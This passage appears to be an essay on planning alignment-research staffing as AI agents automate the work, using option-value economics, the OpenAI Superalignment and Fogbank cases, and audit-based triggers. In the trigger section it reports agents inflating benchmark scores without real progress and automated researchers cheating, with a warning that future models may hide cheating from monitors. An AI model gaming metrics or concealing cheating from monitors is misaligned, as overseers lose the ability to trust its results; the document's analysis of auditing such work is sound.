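Personal rewards can also pull people away from the best split. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists deciding whether to leave their usual work and race to solve an important problem. The winner gets all the credit, and each entrant has a fixed cost to start. In one example, Alice is the strongest scientist, followed by Bob and then Carol, and only two of them can enter and expect to gain. Carol is better off staying out if Alice and Bob are in the race, but Bob is better off staying out if Alice and Carol are in it, even though Alice and Carol will take about 7% longer on average than Alice and Bob would.

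Scientists in this model work on a problem for a share of the credit. Too many may join because part of each one's share comes from rivals who might otherwise have won that credit. Too few may join if society values a quick solution much more than the winner does. Bergstrom and colleagues find that these choices can spread researchers efficiently, but won't necessarily do so.

Alignment researchers also want recognition, and it isn't obvious whether this draws them to early or late scenarios. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people would avoid early-scenario work because, if AI didn't come soon, they would seem to have wasted years on a foolish worry. He also thought people like close, concrete problems, which would pull them towards early-scenario work. Worrying about early AI is now respectable, and work on current models produces papers quickly, so the pull towards early-scenario work may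 well be stronger. That would fit Ord's suspicion that the field is betting on early AI.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people are preparing for each scenario, although Delaney suggests that someone should. Funders are in the best position to count them, because they see many teams' plans before the work begins. They could ask applicants when they expect their work to be useful and what would make it useless, then publish the totals. The totals would have to include teams' planned moves, or forty people could again move to fill a shortage of ten.

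## When is it worth keeping skills that may not be needed?

An ideal split between early and late scenarios is based only on what planners know when they choose it. A year later they will know more, perhaps including whether agents' alignment research is reliable. Keeping a team together lets it act on that information, which it might not be able to do after breaking up. So it can make sense to keep people in alignment research even if the field probably won't need them there. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open.

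### Where the idea comes from

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how valuable it would be in its natural state. Developing the land destroys the wilderness permanently, while an owner who waits can still develop it next year and may know more by then. Comparing only the average benefits of the two uses therefore undervalues preservation, because it leaves out the chance to choose again. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

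Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a similar theory for companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that could build a factory this year or next has the right to invest but no obligation to. It gives up that choice when it builds, so Dixit and Pindyck count the loss as part of the factory's cost. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent.

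In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, Dixit and Pindyck (1995) use the theory to explain why companies keep loss-making operations open. In the mid-1980s, the prices of copper, aluminium and farm products dropped sharply, but most American producers carried on. If they had closed, workers with specialised skills would have scattered to other industries and towns, and bringing them back after a recovery would have been expensive. The ten-person team's funder has much the same problem. However, managers may also keep a plant open because they hate closing it, so their behaviour doesn't prove that the option was worth the losses.

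The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for waiting to have this kind of value. The outcome must be uncertain, the move must be hard to undo, and the decision-maker must learn something by waiting. Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve write in their account of the same literature that the move need only be partly irreversible.

### A team that can wait a year

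Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the ten-person team has to decide at the start of 2027 whether to move to policy. If it moves now, its work is worth 5 units in 2027 and 20 in 2028, but it cannot return to alignment research. If it stays, it produces nothing of value in 2027. There is a 0.4 probability that the field still needs people for alignment research in 2028, in which case the team's research that year is worth 40. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The team could also wait until 2028 to move to policy, where its work that year would be worth 20.

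| Plan | Field needs people (0.4) | Field doesn't (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 2027 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Stay in alignment for both years | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Stay, then move in 2028 in any case | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stay, then choose after learning the answer | 40 | 20 | 28 |

Dixit and Pindyck criticize the standard investment rule for comparing investing today with never investing. Under that rule, the team would compare 25 with 16 and move. But waiting is better if the team will learn the answer before 2028, since the expected value is then 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28.

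If it stayed and learned nothing, it would have to pick one kind of work for 2028, and policy would be the better pick, averaging 20 against 16. Learning is therefore worth 28 − 20 = 8. Fisher writes this as E[max] − max[E], the average result of choosing after the news minus the best average result of choosing before it. The difference can't be negative, because a team can always ignore the news. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a funder who cares only about average results should still count it.

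The chance to wait and learn improves the team's result by only 3 units, not 8, because without any news the team would have moved in 2027 and produced 25. The OECD uses this narrower comparison, and it is the one a funder needs. If keeping the team together for the year cost the equivalent of 4 units, the funder should let the team go, even though the news is worth 8 to a team that stays.

The break-even probability follows from the same figures. If p is the chance that the field still needs people, staying and learning gives

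40p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 20p,

which is more than 25 when p is above 0.25. Without the news, staying beats moving only when 40p is more than 25, so p would have to be above 0.625. Anywhere between those two values, the team should stay only because it will learn something. At 0.3, for example, it should keep skills that it has a 70% chance of never using.

A wider spread of outcomes makes waiting more attractive. If the team's research might be worth 60 instead of 40, but with a probability of only 0.27, its average value would still be about 16. Staying and learning would be worth almost 31, because the team would gain the higher value if the research paid off and could still switch to policy if it didn't.

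The case for staying also depends on the team being unable to return. If it could move to policy for 2027 and come back at full strength, it would get 5 + 28 = 33 and have no reason to wait. Moving first would still be better if the team lost less than 12.5 of the 40 units because of the year away.

The example makes a weak assumption that a team arriving in 2028 does policy work worth 20 straight away, so the low figure for 2027 reflects a lack of opportunities that year. If the figure is low because newcomers need a year to become useful, then a team that arrives in 2028 will also produce only 5, and staying gives 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 5 = 19. The advantage of staying disappears once a year's delay reduces the team's policy output by a quarter. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty with climate change, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. So a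 team has a better case for waiting if its alternative is answering legislators' technical questions, which it could start quickly, than if it hopes to become a group that officials consult.

The OECD chapter found few estimates of how large option value is in practice. In one study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. Option value is likely to matter less than proper valuation for research teams too. For example, if alignment research in 2028 would be worth 32 units instead of 40, the team should move, however good the news.

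### Will the news come in time?

The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if ignorance can't be resolved. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks this is roughly the situation with transformative AI. He expects the uncertainty about its date to be "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us", when only crude reactions will still be possible. If the team were waiting for that uncertainty to be resolved, staying would be worth 20 and moving 25, so it should move.

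But the team needs to know whether people will still have useful alignment research to do in 2028, not when AI could take over the world. Evidence about the first question should come earlier and a piece at a time. Hobbhahn's distinction in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* implies this, since AI can carry out human-designed procedures well before it supplies the ideas. Ord would probably agree, since one of the mistakes he lists in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is assuming that capabilities arrive together.

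Some of this news is already available. OpenAI's success rates and METR's test of AI-designed evaluations would have helped someone decide whether to hire a person to run experiments or one to design them, even though neither result settled when transformative AI will arrive.

More evidence should come in 2027. Africa forecast that by April, AI would be able to complete tasks lasting about 2.5 days (of 24 hours each) if progress returns to its older, slower trend, 4 to 5 days in his middle case, and 15 to 18 days in his fastest. The fastest forecast is about three times the slowest for October 2026 and six or seven times the slowest for April, so a planner should find the three cases easier to tell apart by then, eight months before the team has to choose its work for 2028. But METR's estimate for a single model early in 2026 had a twelvefold range, so ruling out a case may take results from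 several models.

The news has to be accurate as well as early. Suppose the team acts on a signal that is right with probability q, whichever answer is true. Staying is then worth 8 + 20q, which is 28 for a perfect signal but only 24 for one that is right 80% of the time. The team should stay only if the signal is right at least 85% of the time.

Timing matters about as much. If the answer comes partway through 2028, the team spends the first part of the year on alignment research that may be useless. It loses one unit for each month of delay, so staying is worthwhile only if the answer comes by the end of March.

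Reports of what agents can do may fail the accuracy test, because they don't show whether anyone can rely on the results. Suppose the 40% chance that the field still needs people splits into a 20% chance that automation is late and a 20% chance that it is plentiful but unreliable. A team that looks only at success rates will correctly stay in research if automation is late, but will mistakenly leave for policy if it is unreliable. Staying is then worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24, one less than moving in 2027. With these numbers, keeping the team together is better than moving in 2027 only if somebody finds out how reliable the agents are.

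That kind of news may not arrive on its own. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever the decision-maker did. Published success rates fit that assumption, because the team could read them from an office in Washington. But someone has to look for errors in agents' research, and the people best able to do that are the ones deciding whether to leave. Dixit and Pindyck say that companies facing uncertainty should speed up investments that reveal information, even while they delay others.

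The team could spend 2027 on such a test. It might take a random sample of 100 conclusions that agents had reached, work through each from scratch, and count the serious errors. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the agents' conclusions contained serious errors of the kind it can find. The test would not reveal errors that experts overlook, though planting errors in the sample would help a little by showing how often the team misses them. The results would come years before Ord's uncertainty was resolved, and a high error rate would show that the field still needed the team.

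Carrying on with the old experiments would teach the team much less. One common mistake listed in Ord's interview is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A team could easily make this mistake while telling its funder that it was preserving option value.

### Saving money instead of keeping people

A funder can't store researchers' working hours, but can invest the money that would have paid for them and buy labour when the need is clearer. Unlike research skills, money doesn't require practice to maintain, and it can go to any cause. If AI labour becomes good and plentiful, a large cash reserve might seem a better way to keep options open than a large reserve of people.

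Will MacAskill makes the case for saving in a 2026 podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* He thinks philanthropists who expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so fast that progress speeds up enormously, could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing well, because markets haven't priced it in. He also rejects the common view that they must spend everything before AI reaches human level. During the explosion, they could buy AI researchers that truly substitute for people, so slow hiring would no longer hold them back. They could direct those researchers to neglected subjects, including interpretability, and might find great bargains while larger institutions were still adapting.

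He sees several weaknesses in this case. New money might crowd out the saver's, and the saver's values might drift over a long wait. The saver could guard against drift by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution, but would lose some of the flexibility that saving was meant to preserve. His main worry is that learning to give on a large scale may take a series of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can compress. This would be a philanthropic example of serial depth in Ord's sense.

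Carol N (2026) disagreed with MacAskill in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the funding platform Manifund. In a draft she had seen, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She suggested 30 to 50%.

Her main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. Many of the people who expect to give most already hold shares in AI companies, so if AI investments rise tenfold, their wealth will as well. She imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until that $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be 1%. If a gift's effect is proportional to its share of the total, waiting makes the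 gift 50 times less effective.

The factor of 50 depends on how much other donors will give. Another online estimate puts the total available for AI safety philanthropy at almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic, and mentions someone else's figure of $40 billion. If $100 billion grew tenfold and donors then spread it over ten years, they would give $100 billion a year. The saver's $10 billion would be about a tenth of the total, so waiting would have cut the saver's share by a factor of five. Shares are also a poor measure if a dollar buys far more research later. Still, someone who invests in the same companies as everyone else shouldn't expect their share to grow much.

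Carol N also objects to giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment once it is more powerful, which sounds to her like letting AI take over. She would rather spend while people still have some control. She thinks giving now creates better opportunities within one to five years, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks the best use of money today will often be spending that lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the critical time. She replies that ordinary grants already do much of that.

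Mowshowitz is far less sympathetic to saving. A commenter on Carol N's post quotes him as saying that by the time the money has grown, people will either have lost already or be winning with abundant funds, and the best chances to make a difference will have passed. Carol N attributed the disagreement to MacAskill's view of the future. He thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he puts relatively more weight on making a surviving world better than on survival itself, and how to improve that world may become clearer later. A funder of alignment research who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover can't use that reason for waiting, because the work has to be finished before a takeover would happen.

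There is less disagreement about whether small donors should wait. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for them. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay from May 2026, urges individual donors and small grantmakers to give before the expected influx of money arrives, and to start neglected projects that the largest funders won't. Its author works in AI safety communications and fieldbuilding, which would benefit from such giving.

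A funder could also pay to develop projects that can use AI labour before paying for the labour itself. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by someone at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, asks funders to reward projects that could usefully spend over $100 million on computing power or model fees. Most safety projects today couldn't usefully spend that much, and developing one that could would take people and time now. The funder could wait to decide on the $100 million until it had seen how well AI agents do the work.

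None of these plans provides people who can judge the results. At the rates in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a year of the ten-person team's work costs $3 million. If the funder closed the team and invested that sum, and it grew tenfold, the resulting $30 million would buy 7.5 million hours of agents' work at $4 an hour. If every 100 hours produced one result, and a person needed half a day to check it, checking them all would take about 150 person-years, equal to a year's work by a fifth of the people now in technical AI safety. Even checking a small sample would require people with the team's experience.

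Saved money will be a good substitute for a team of experienced checkers only if AI becomes reliable enough that nobody has to judge its work. If it doesn't, the team's skills will matter most. Money could not quickly produce people with those skills, and AI reviewers would tend to share the mistakes of the agents they check. A funder who wants to save should therefore still pay for such a team, which costs very little compared with the sums that MacAskill and Carol N are debating.

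### What idle people cost

Keeping a team in reserve has drawbacks besides the salaries. Unlike cash or wild land, the team's members change while they wait, and they can leave.

Skills are likely to fade, or at least become outdated. In the example, the team gains from waiting only if its alignment work keeps at least about 81% of its value, since 0.4 × 32.5 + 0.6 × 20 = 25 and 32.5 is about 81% of 40. A year spent only waiting could plausibly reduce that value by more than 19%, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly alignment researchers' skills decline.

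Departures do more harm, because people who leave aren't available for policy work either. If one of the ten leaves and the rest work as before, staying is worth nine tenths of 28, or 25.2, and the team is barely better off than if it had moved. If two leave, staying is worth 22.4. The first to leave may also be the most valuable, since a senior researcher with other offers has the least reason to stay on a team whose funder thinks agents will probably make it unnecessary. If that person accounted for 15% of what the team could do, losing them alone would make waiting a mistake.

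Low morale makes such departures more likely. People mostly join alignment research because they think the problem is urgent. If they spend a year on standby, they may look for urgent work elsewhere, or stay and become careless.

AI companies are the obvious place for these researchers to go because they have the best models. Someone who leaves to work on alignment at a company still contributes to the field, and may achieve more there. But people outside the company lose someone who could check its work without depending on it for a salary. If the researcher ends up making models more capable, the field may lose more than if the whole team had moved to policy.

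Higher pay would help keep people who get outside offers, but it wouldn't stop their skills from fading. Giving them useful work would be better. Rechecking a sample of agents' research keeps people in practice, particularly if they reach their own conclusion before they see the agent's, and it produces the information the team is waiting for. They could also spend the year supervising junior researchers. If such work were worth 3 units in 2027, the team could lose two members and staying would still be worth 25.4 units, slightly more than moving.

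It may not have to keep everyone, either. Arrow and Fisher's result is for all-or-nothing choices, and later economists found that it often fails when people can choose how much to commit. Suppose that four of the ten could do 28 of the 40 units of alignment work, because the first few checkers catch most of the serious mistakes. If those four stay and learn the answer, they are worth 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 8 = 16. The six who move to policy are worth 15, so the total is 31, compared with 28 for keeping the whole team and 25 for moving it. If all ten contributed equally to alignment work, the four who stay would be worth only 11.2 and the total would be 26.2, so keeping the whole team would be better.

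Other teams' plans affect that number too. If several are already keeping good checkers, another group in reserve adds less, so this team can move more of its people, provided the others aren't counting on it to keep its own checkers.

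## Which moves can be undone, and what should trigger them?

The case for keeping the ten-person team together for a year assumed that members who moved to policy could never come back, but few moves are that permanent. A team leader can reverse a project assignment within days. Closing a team is much harder to undo, because a funder who regrets it has to rehire ten people who have since taken other jobs.

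The table below ranks nine moves by how long it would take to restart the old activity, and lists what would stay lost even after a restart. Most of the times are rough estimates. The row on dissolving a team draws on what happened at OpenAI in 2024, and the last row draws on the US nuclear weapons programme, which had to relearn how to make a material called Fogbank.

| Move | Time to undo | What stays lost | Basis |
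|---|---|---|---|
| Change tasks within a team | days to weeks | progress on interrupted experiments | estimate |
| Adopt AI tools | weeks | set-up time, and some practice in working without them | estimate |
| Resize a fellowship cohort | 6 to 12 months | the fellows turned away, or the mentors' time spent on extra ones | programmes take in cohorts once or twice a year |
| Freeze junior hiring | 6 to 12 months | the missing intake, and later the seniors it would have produced | estimate |
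| Start a PhD | up to a year | time already spent, and the job given up for it | estimate |
| Retrain for policy | about a year | up-to-date technical skills | estimate |
| Dissolve a team | 1 to 2 years | the people who leave, and their habits of working together | time estimated, losses from OpenAI |
| End a training programme | 2 to 3 years | mentors, and a reputation with applicants and employers | estimate |
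| Leave review of results to AI | 2 years or more | people able to check, and any decision based on a wrong result | estimate, partly from Fogbank |

The hiring freeze is worse than its place in the table suggests, because the resulting shortage of mentors appears only years later. Leaving review to AI comes last in the table because an organisation can't undo a mistake until someone notices it, and the people most likely to notice this one would already have left.

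### What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI far more intelligent than themselves. According to Fortune (2024), the company pledged 20% of its existing computing power to the problem and aimed to solve it within four years.

OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that co-founder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models.

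By August, Schulman had left too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists him as one of eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future, more general AI, and that about 16 remained. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

Closing the team probably didn't cause all of these losses. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, counted safety staff in general, and he described people "individually giving up" and leaving gradually over the year. A team that trusted its employer might lose fewer people. OpenAI later disbanded another small team, whose job was to promote the company's mission, and transferred all seven of its staff to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

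The field lost much less than OpenAI did. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to work on several topics, including automated alignment research. Another Fortune (2024) article described his new job as sounding almost identical to his old one. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the eight on Goldman's list, also went to Anthropic. Both men worked on the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, which built on a method that Collin Burns, also on the list, published with colleagues in 2023. Kirchner also co-authored the study in which agents beat 28 people at fixing known alignment failures.

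A funder who cares about the whole field should worry more about whether a team's members stay in research than about whether the team survives. OpenAI was worse off than the field because, although it could have announced a new Superalignment team the day after disbanding the first, several of the people it needed were soon working for a competitor.

### How the US relearned to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, then stopped production and dismantled almost all of the equipment. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76 warhead. But according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and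 almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left.

The NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in a small pilot plant that had survived and look for a substitute that was easier to make.

The agency didn't follow through on any of this. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes after 2003, and although it restored some in 2004, the plant did less work than planned. The agency gave up on the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could again. In March 2007 it discovered problems in its final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

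GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping a different plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of the technicians waiting to assemble the warheads. Keeping the plant and its technicians ready therefore cost slightly more than fixing the cause of the delay.

Engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, according to a Los Alamos weapons laboratory journal article recounted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new process made purer Fogbank than the old one, but the warheads needed the impurity, so the engineers had to change the process to put it back. Research teams may depend on similar details without knowing it. For example, a team might always discard the first few runs after changing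 a model's settings, but never write this down because it seems trivial.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but conceded that retirements had made the job harder. The Center argued separately that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise.

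GAO's findings give that argument some support, because the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the final delay. But even a perfectly managed programme would have needed a new plant and two years of practice. Those two years are a fairer estimate of the time needed to recover a lost skill than the eight years between the decision to restart and the first warhead.

Alignment research needs no special plant, and researchers publish much of what they learn, so it might take less time to recover. But the loss would be harder to notice, because an organisation that can no longer check AI research would have no equivalent of the bad batches from which the NNSA could tell something was wrong.

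### Is a research programme easier to stop than to start?

One online essay considers whether AI safety research could do harm, for instance by making AI systems seem safe enough to deploy when they aren't. It still favours continuing when in doubt, arguing that stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. A reader replied that the opposite is often true, because once people are paid to do something, it can be very hard to stop them, especially if only experts in the work can judge whether it is worth doing. The essayist found this reasonable.

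Fogbank supports both of them. The government ended production with a simple decision, then needed years to restart it. The substitute was also hard to drop. By August 2009 the NNSA was making good Fogbank and said it did not need a substitute, but it was still working to certify one. It said that it wanted protection against future problems and that taxpayers' money had already gone into the project. The first reason could justify finishing the work, but the second is the kind that keeps a programme going after it is no longer needed.

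How easy it is to stop depends largely on who has to judge the work. OpenAI's leaders could end a team within weeks because they didn't need its agreement. The funder of the ten-person team is in a weaker position because it relies on those ten people to tell it whether agents' results are any good. Their judgments would affect whether they keep their jobs, so even scrupulous researchers might set the standard for agents a little too high. The funder can reduce this problem by having an outsider choose which results the team checks, and by agreeing with the team beforehand on how it will respond to each outcome.

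*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models an AI lab that gives safety research a constant share of its computing power. In the model, choosing the share before anyone knows how well the safety technology works is only slightly worse than choosing it afterward, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. A lab can reassign computing power much faster than a person can change careers, so the loss from committing people early should be larger.

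### What a trigger should measure

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts the next step of a staged shift. Benchmark scores are convenient triggers because other people publish them. But if the team had agreed to disband once agents beat human researchers at an open alignment problem, the weak-to-strong experiment would have met that condition within five days, even though the method the researchers then tried on a production model gave no clear improvement.

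Agents can also raise a score without making progress. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was often right, so it could score well without the weak model's supervision. On coding problems, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. The researchers therefore used both sets of problems only to test methods that agents had developed elsewhere.

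A better trigger would be the test suggested earlier for 2027, in which the team reworks 100 of the agents' conclusions. The team could repeat it every six months, with an outsider drawing the sample at random and slipping in some reports with known errors. At two days per conclusion, the audits would occupy nearly two of the ten people full-time.

The share of planted errors that the experts catch can greatly change the estimate of real errors. Suppose the experts find two serious errors in the 100 real conclusions. If they caught 60% of the planted errors, there are probably three or four real errors in total. If they caught only 25%, about the rate reviewers managed in the worst of the manuscript trials, there are probably eight. It takes a fair number of planted errors to tell these cases apart. Experts who catch 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the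 team should pool the figures from several audits.

The planted errors should also resemble the ones AI makes, which may differ from those people would invent. The outsider could reuse errors that earlier audits uncovered. Even then, the audit would miss a false assumption that the experts shared with the agents.

Each kind of work needs its own audit. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running alignment experiments from conceptual research and from the direct work of making a particular AI system more aligned. It groups benchmark design with conceptual research, even though researchers today usually do it alongside their experiments. On that view, a run of good audits of experiments is a reason to let agents run experiments, but not to let them decide what to measure.

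Cotton-Barratt also thinks that techniques for direct alignment work that succeeded on one generation of AI may fail on the next, so the team should repeat its audits when the model changes. Methods of catching bad research can also stop working. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating by its automated researchers, because the model's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. If a later audit finds less cheating, the agents may have become more honest or better at hiding it.

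Published thresholds in this area tend to concern safeguards rather than staffing. For example, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks which arrangements of AI developing AI call for stronger protection. Staffing has also been raised, in a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that asked under what conditions humans should stop pursuing technical AI safety careers.

In another online discussion, a researcher said people could stop working on alignment once enough people he respected thought it was solved. Another answer was that people should stop when they no longer have an advantage over AI at the work. The first condition would be met very late, and respected experts can share a mistake. The second addresses the right question, but someone still has to turn it into something a team can observe, such as an audit result.

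### Different thresholds for leaving and returning

Audits are noisy, and a team that reacted to every result would waste a lot of time moving people back and forth. Suppose experts would find serious errors in 5% of agents' conclusions, and this rate never changes. The team moves people out when an audit of 100 conclusions finds fewer than five errors, and brings them back when it finds five or more. By chance alone, 44% of audits will find fewer than five errors and 56% will find five or more, so the team would reverse itself after about half of its audits, or roughly once a year.

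The team can avoid this by setting the thresholds further apart. If people leave only after an audit with two errors or fewer, and return only after one with eight or more, each result has about a one in eight chance. The team would then move people by mistake about once in four years. A thermostat has a similar gap between its on and off temperatures, so that the heating doesn't keep starting and stopping.

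With the wider gap, the team could still respond to large changes. If agents improved until experts found errors in only 1% of their conclusions, an audit would have a 92% chance of triggering the move out. If a new model raised the error rate to 12%, an audit would have a 92% chance of triggering the move back. The team would react more slowly to small changes, but those matter less.

The harder a move is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Under the earlier break-even rule, if moving too late would lose 4, a change that the team could undo in a few weeks might lose only 0.25 if made too early, and would be worth making at a 6% chance of reliable automation. If a change were harder to undo and making it too early would lose 12, the team should wait until it was 75% sure of reliable automation.

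The ten-person team might then shift in stages as follows, using audits of the specified experiments. An audit counts as good only if the experts also catch at least 60% of the planted errors.

| Step | Trigger for taking it | Trigger for reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run the specified experiments, and all ten people stay to direct and check them | one audit with five errors or fewer | one audit with eight or more |
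| Three people move to policy | one audit with two or fewer | one audit with eight or more |
| Three more move, leaving four checkers | two audits in a row with two or fewer, the second on a newer model | one audit with eight or more |

Requiring two good audits in a row makes the third step much safer. If the true rate stayed at 5%, any given pair of audits would have about a 1 in 70 chance of meeting the condition. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be 85%, provided the experts kept catching enough planted errors.

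No step removes the last four people and leaves all review to AI, because every trigger in the right-hand column depends on experts who can find errors. Without them, the team could not learn that it should reverse the other steps. If AI reviewers came to catch planted errors as well as the four do, the funder could keep fewer than four people, but it should keep some human audits for as long as it wants to be able to change its mind.

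### Starting before the signal arrives

Triggers also have to allow for how long a move takes. Suppose one of the researchers needs twelve months to retrain for policy, and the audits give six months' warning before agents can replace her current work. If she waits for the warning, she will be ready six months late.

She could start training now instead, and drop out after six months if the warning doesn't come. With a false start she would lose six months of research, and by waiting she would lose six months of policy work if agents did turn out to be ready. These losses are equal, so she should start now if she thinks agents are more likely than not to be ready in a year. If she couldn't leave the course early, she would lose twelve months to a false start, and the break-even probability would rise to 12 / (12 + 6), or 67%. Courses that people can leave halfway are therefore valuable when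 it is unclear when agents will be ready.

The NNSA's trouble with Fogbank came partly from a similar calculation. It decided it needed two years for relearning and worked backwards to a date for opening the plant, but it left no slack in the construction schedule. When construction overran, the time for relearning shrank. An alignment team should likewise allow for the time its audit takes. If it spends six months auditing the previous six months' results, the agents it audited may be up to a year old by the time it finishes.

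General measures of progress, such as OpenAI's success rates, are poor triggers for closing a team, but they are available sooner than a careful audit. They are good enough to justify small early steps, such as sending one person on a policy course or writing up projects for agents to run. Whether anyone else follows then depends on the audits.

Some moves take so long that the team can't wait for a trigger before starting them. If earning officials' trust takes three years, anyone who hopes to be advising them by 2030 has to start in January 2027, before the team has audited anything. The team could assign two of its ten people to this work then. If the first year's audits went badly and both came back, the team would have lost two of the twenty person-years it had planned to spend on experiments.
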